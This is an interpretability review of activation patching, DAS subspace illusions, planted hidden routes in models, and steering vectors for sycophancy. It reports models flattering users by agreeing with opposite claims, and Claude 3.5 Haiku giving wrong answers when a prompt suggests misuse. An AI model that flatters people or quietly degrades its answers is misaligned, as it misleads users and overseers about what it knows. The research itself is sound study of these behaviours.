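Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small send to the name movers. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

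They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction in the MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested each direction by patching between sentences with the names in opposite orders, using new names and templates. The score is the percentage by which patching reduces the logit difference. A score above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

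| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction, the part that doesn't affect the layer's output, eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer. The residual direction kept nearly all of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. For the residual direction, "disconnected" only means that the part doesn't affect the name movers' queries, since every direction in the residual stream can affect some later head.

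They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a strong effect. This is good evidence that the search doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

A similar experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL gave the same pattern and suggests why ROME can edit layers that causal tracing doesn't select. ROME adds a matrix $ab^\top$ to the layer's second weight matrix, so the layer's output changes by $(b^\top x)\,a$ when its neurons have activity $x$. The vector $b$ can detect activity that identifies the subject even if that activity didn't affect the output under the original weights. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions along single directions, which worked well in layers 20 to 35. These interventions almost completely failed without their disconnected parts. An edit can therefore work by making the layer's output depend on activity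 that previously didn't affect it.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accept most of the measurements but reject the word "illusion". They see the measurements as facts about how a network represents information. Natural activations generally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part.

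A toy network from the original paper shows how the test would reject a direction that the network really uses. The network copies its input $x$ to two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_3$, keeps $h_2$ at zero, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The signal passes through $h_3$, so patching along its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, should count as a genuine explanation. But removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the full direction gives an output of 5, while the reduced one gives 1.8 and so moves the output only 20% as far.

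The 20% figure depends on the length of the reduced vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the reduced vector to that length restores the output to 5. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this network. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the supposedly illusory direction, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output depends on a single weighted sum of the hidden units, so both directions have the same connected part. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this toy network, although it did separate the two learned directions in GPT-2.

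A second objection is that the effect is small. Patching along the MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, while patching along the residual direction changed about 70% in Wu and colleagues' own replication. They would call the MLP finding a null result. They point out that the logit score can change a lot when nothing important has changed. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

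The GPT-2 result isn't that trivial, though. The logit difference averaged about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall leaves about 1.9, and the right name goes from about 33 times as probable as the wrong one to about 6.5 times. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. But someone who used DAS and looked only at the share of answers changed would not have been misled here.

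The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction came from a single pair of facts, so the search could have found one that simply produces the other fact's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The criticism weakens the evidence from those patches, but not the link to ROME, which is based on edits made with ROME itself.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe the MLP layer. It may take no part in the task, in which case the patch creates a new route through it, or it may contain two real signals that cancel, like the two diagonals in the example with $d$ and $m$. Ordinary runs can't show which description is right because the two signals always change together. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, but they think cancellation is less likely. Their argument implies that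 almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained signals that happen to cancel. The result with random weights also supports their view. Under either description, the layer as a whole passes on almost none of the position signal, so a circuit for this behaviour can leave it out.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

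Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because no signal from an earlier layer at that token can bypass it. This makes the illusion less likely, but patching their residual direction still had more effect than patching the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up to the effect of patching them all at once, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the example with $d$ and $m$, the two parts have effects of $+1$ and $-1$, so patching both has an effect of zero.

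DAS usually searches for the largest possible effect, so it tends to find directions that move the answer further than replacing the whole state does. On film reviews, a direction it found just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 3.0 times as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same across fourteen models. A larger learned effect is therefore not better evidence that the direction has isolated a concept.

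Another option is to ignore the effect during the search. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for parts of an activation that are as independent of each other as possible. In the example, the values along the two diagonals are always equal, so they are completely dependent, and this method would not separate them.

### Planting a route on purpose

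Nobody knows the right route in a real model, so it is hard to tell how often interventions use the wrong one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit becomes active only when the model's internal state goes further in some direction than on any test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the unit off showed whether an intervention had relied on it.

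DAS found these routes easily. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on a planted route when the route produced unusual activity in individual neurons. In a verb-agreement task, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The routes were designed to be easy to exploit, so these results show what a search will do if a shortcut exists, not how common shortcuts are.

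On the pronoun task, two measures of how far the patched activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying successes that used a planted route, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. A small, natural-looking change may be enough to trigger a shortcut, while genuine success can require a larger one.

Liu and Chen got better results by checking later layers. They reran each patched model with every later neuron held within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. They then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified the planted routes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their usual range. When each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

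In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS could not use its usual direction or the main direction in which activations vary. In one such test on verb agreement, the check flagged 49 of 154 successes. But the same check had detected at most 2.6% of planted routes that used only unusual combinations of neuron values. The low rate is therefore some evidence that successful interventions rarely rely on neurons with extreme values, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on unusual combinations.

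### Steering and the model's own route

Steering raises the same question as patching. If adding a direction makes a model less sycophantic, does the model also use that direction when it flatters someone without steering? *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) looked for two circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to investigate this. One carries the effect of steering from the direction to the output, and the other sets the activation's value along that direction.

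They found the sycophancy direction by comparing responses to opposite instructions, and steered at layer 20. EAP-IG then selected 2,998 connections that carry the effect forward. A language model scored the answers to 64 new questions for sycophancy:

| Condition | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 80.2 |
| Full steering | 38.7 |
| Steering through the circuit only | 39.4 |
| Steering through a random circuit only | 79.7 |
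| Steering with the circuit blocked | 80.0 |
| Steering with a random circuit blocked | 37.0 |

These connections carry nearly all the effect of steering, while random circuits of the same size carry almost none. The earlier circuit, which connects the input to the direction, was much harder to find. The largest one had 14,656 connections and recovered 77% of the difference in the direction's value, below the researchers' threshold of 85%.

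The two sizes exaggerate the contrast, because the search before layer 20 had far more connections to choose from. The earlier circuit is smaller as a share of the available connections, at 3.1% against 4.3%. The lower faithfulness is better evidence of a mismatch. So is a test that changed the instruction instead of only the value along the direction, where a circuit needed 200,000 connections to recover 83% of the difference.

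In the most direct comparison, the researchers gave the model a sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its layer-20 state with values from a run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the value along the steering direction removed 29.7% of the instruction's effect on which answer the model preferred. Replacing everything except that value removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. So the model uses this direction, but most of the instruction's effect doesn't depend on it. The match was closer for refusal, where restoring the refusal direction alone recovered 94% of the refusal signal lost when the researchers disabled the earlier circuit.

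The study covers one model and measured the replacement effects on stored answers instead of newly generated text. It still shows why a clean circuit for steering is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour. Any direction that changes the output must act through some later components, even if the model rarely uses that direction without steering.

### Two kinds of agreement

A steering direction can also affect more than the behavior it is named for. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with a user's statement and, separately, with the opposite statement. The model often agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which suggests sycophancy. It agreed that the Earth is round but not that it is flat.

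Buchan built a steering direction from the difference between disagreement and agreement, and added it at layer 8. Agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics, from a baseline of 93%, and by 14% on correct factual statements, from a baseline of 96%. A researcher using a standard evaluation would have counted the first drop as a success and missed the second, because such evaluations test only statements that the model should reject.

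The activations for the two kinds of agreement mostly vary along different directions. Their overlap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. But the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both groups, so there was no obvious way to use it to target only one. Buchan concludes that researchers may not be able to steer a distinction even when they can read it from activations.

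The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because Buchan tested only one direction, built from both kinds of agreement together, and not one built to separate them. The steering also affected sycophantic agreement far more than the other kind, which the overlap doesn't explain. Buchan suggests that the difference may develop while the model writes its answer, or that individual attention heads carry it.

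A simpler possibility is that the model's preferences are stronger for facts. A preference of 3 logits for "yes" gives 95% agreement, and a preference of 8 gives almost 100%. A push of 5 logits towards "no" would lower the first to 12% but the second only to 95%. Buchan argues that the similar starting rates rule out this kind of explanation, but preferences of very different strengths can produce similar rates this close to 100%. Measuring the logits would test whether the strengths differ.

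### Testing explanations before steering

It is best to consider other explanations before the intervention, when each can still lead to a different prediction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt suggested that the user would misuse the answer.

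The researchers considered three explanations. The model might come to treat the wrong answer as correct. It might select the right answer but then reverse the choice in a late layer. Or something might stop its attention heads from selecting the right answer.

The researchers first examined ordinary runs. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right answer in about 93% of cases, which counts against the first explanation. The heads that normally select the answer often attended more to the wrong one, which counts against a late reversal. The remaining explanation was interference with attention, which the researchers traced to a feature that is active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative.

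If this explanation is right, suppressing the feature should restore both the heads' attention and the model's accuracy. When the researchers suppressed it, accuracy rose to 93% and the heads' attention shifted back to the right answers. Suppressing the feature only where some middle-layer heads form their queries worked equally well. Because the researchers had predicted the mechanism as well as the result, this is stronger evidence than a change in accuracy alone.

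This account is incomplete. In the proposed mechanism, the feature interacts with a second feature that responds to harmful content, but suppressing the second feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy. Anthropic suggests that several features may share the second feature's role. The update compares the two features' interaction with those of 1,000 random pairs, but reports no similar control for the steering.

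### Checks on an intervention

Several checks can show whether an intervention is misleading, although each leaves some possibilities open:

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | They change the behaviour too | A learned direction that uses the wrong route |
| Coherence of the output | The text breaks down as steering gets stronger | A fluent answer from the wrong route |
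| Patching the whole activation | The part has a much larger effect than the whole | A direction trained to match the whole effect |
| Restoring one direction after damage | Little of the behaviour returns | Other directions that could also restore it |
| Natural prompt contrasts | The direction explains little of the difference | Components that are the same on both prompts |

The first two checks mainly rule out general damage. In Buchan's study, random directions produced a gap of 7.3 percentage points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 74.6 for the steering direction. At least 88% of responses remained valid at the strength used in the main test, but fewer than 68% did at twice that strength. The steering direction passed both checks and still reduced agreement with correct facts, so researchers should also test behaviour that the intervention is supposed to leave unchanged.

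Researchers should repeat that test with different prompts. When Buchan steered at half the main strength, agreement with correct facts fell by 3% with the original casual prompt and by 30% with a neutral prompt.

Restoring a direction is most informative when researchers also restore the whole state. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether a weak result means the direction is incomplete or the damage also affected other layers and tokens.

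Natural prompt contrasts can find components that a search based on the steering direction would miss. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used opposite instructions to select 50 connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing them lowered the sycophancy score from 80 to 46, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it to 72. The selected connections accounted for only 8.7% of the difference along the steering direction.
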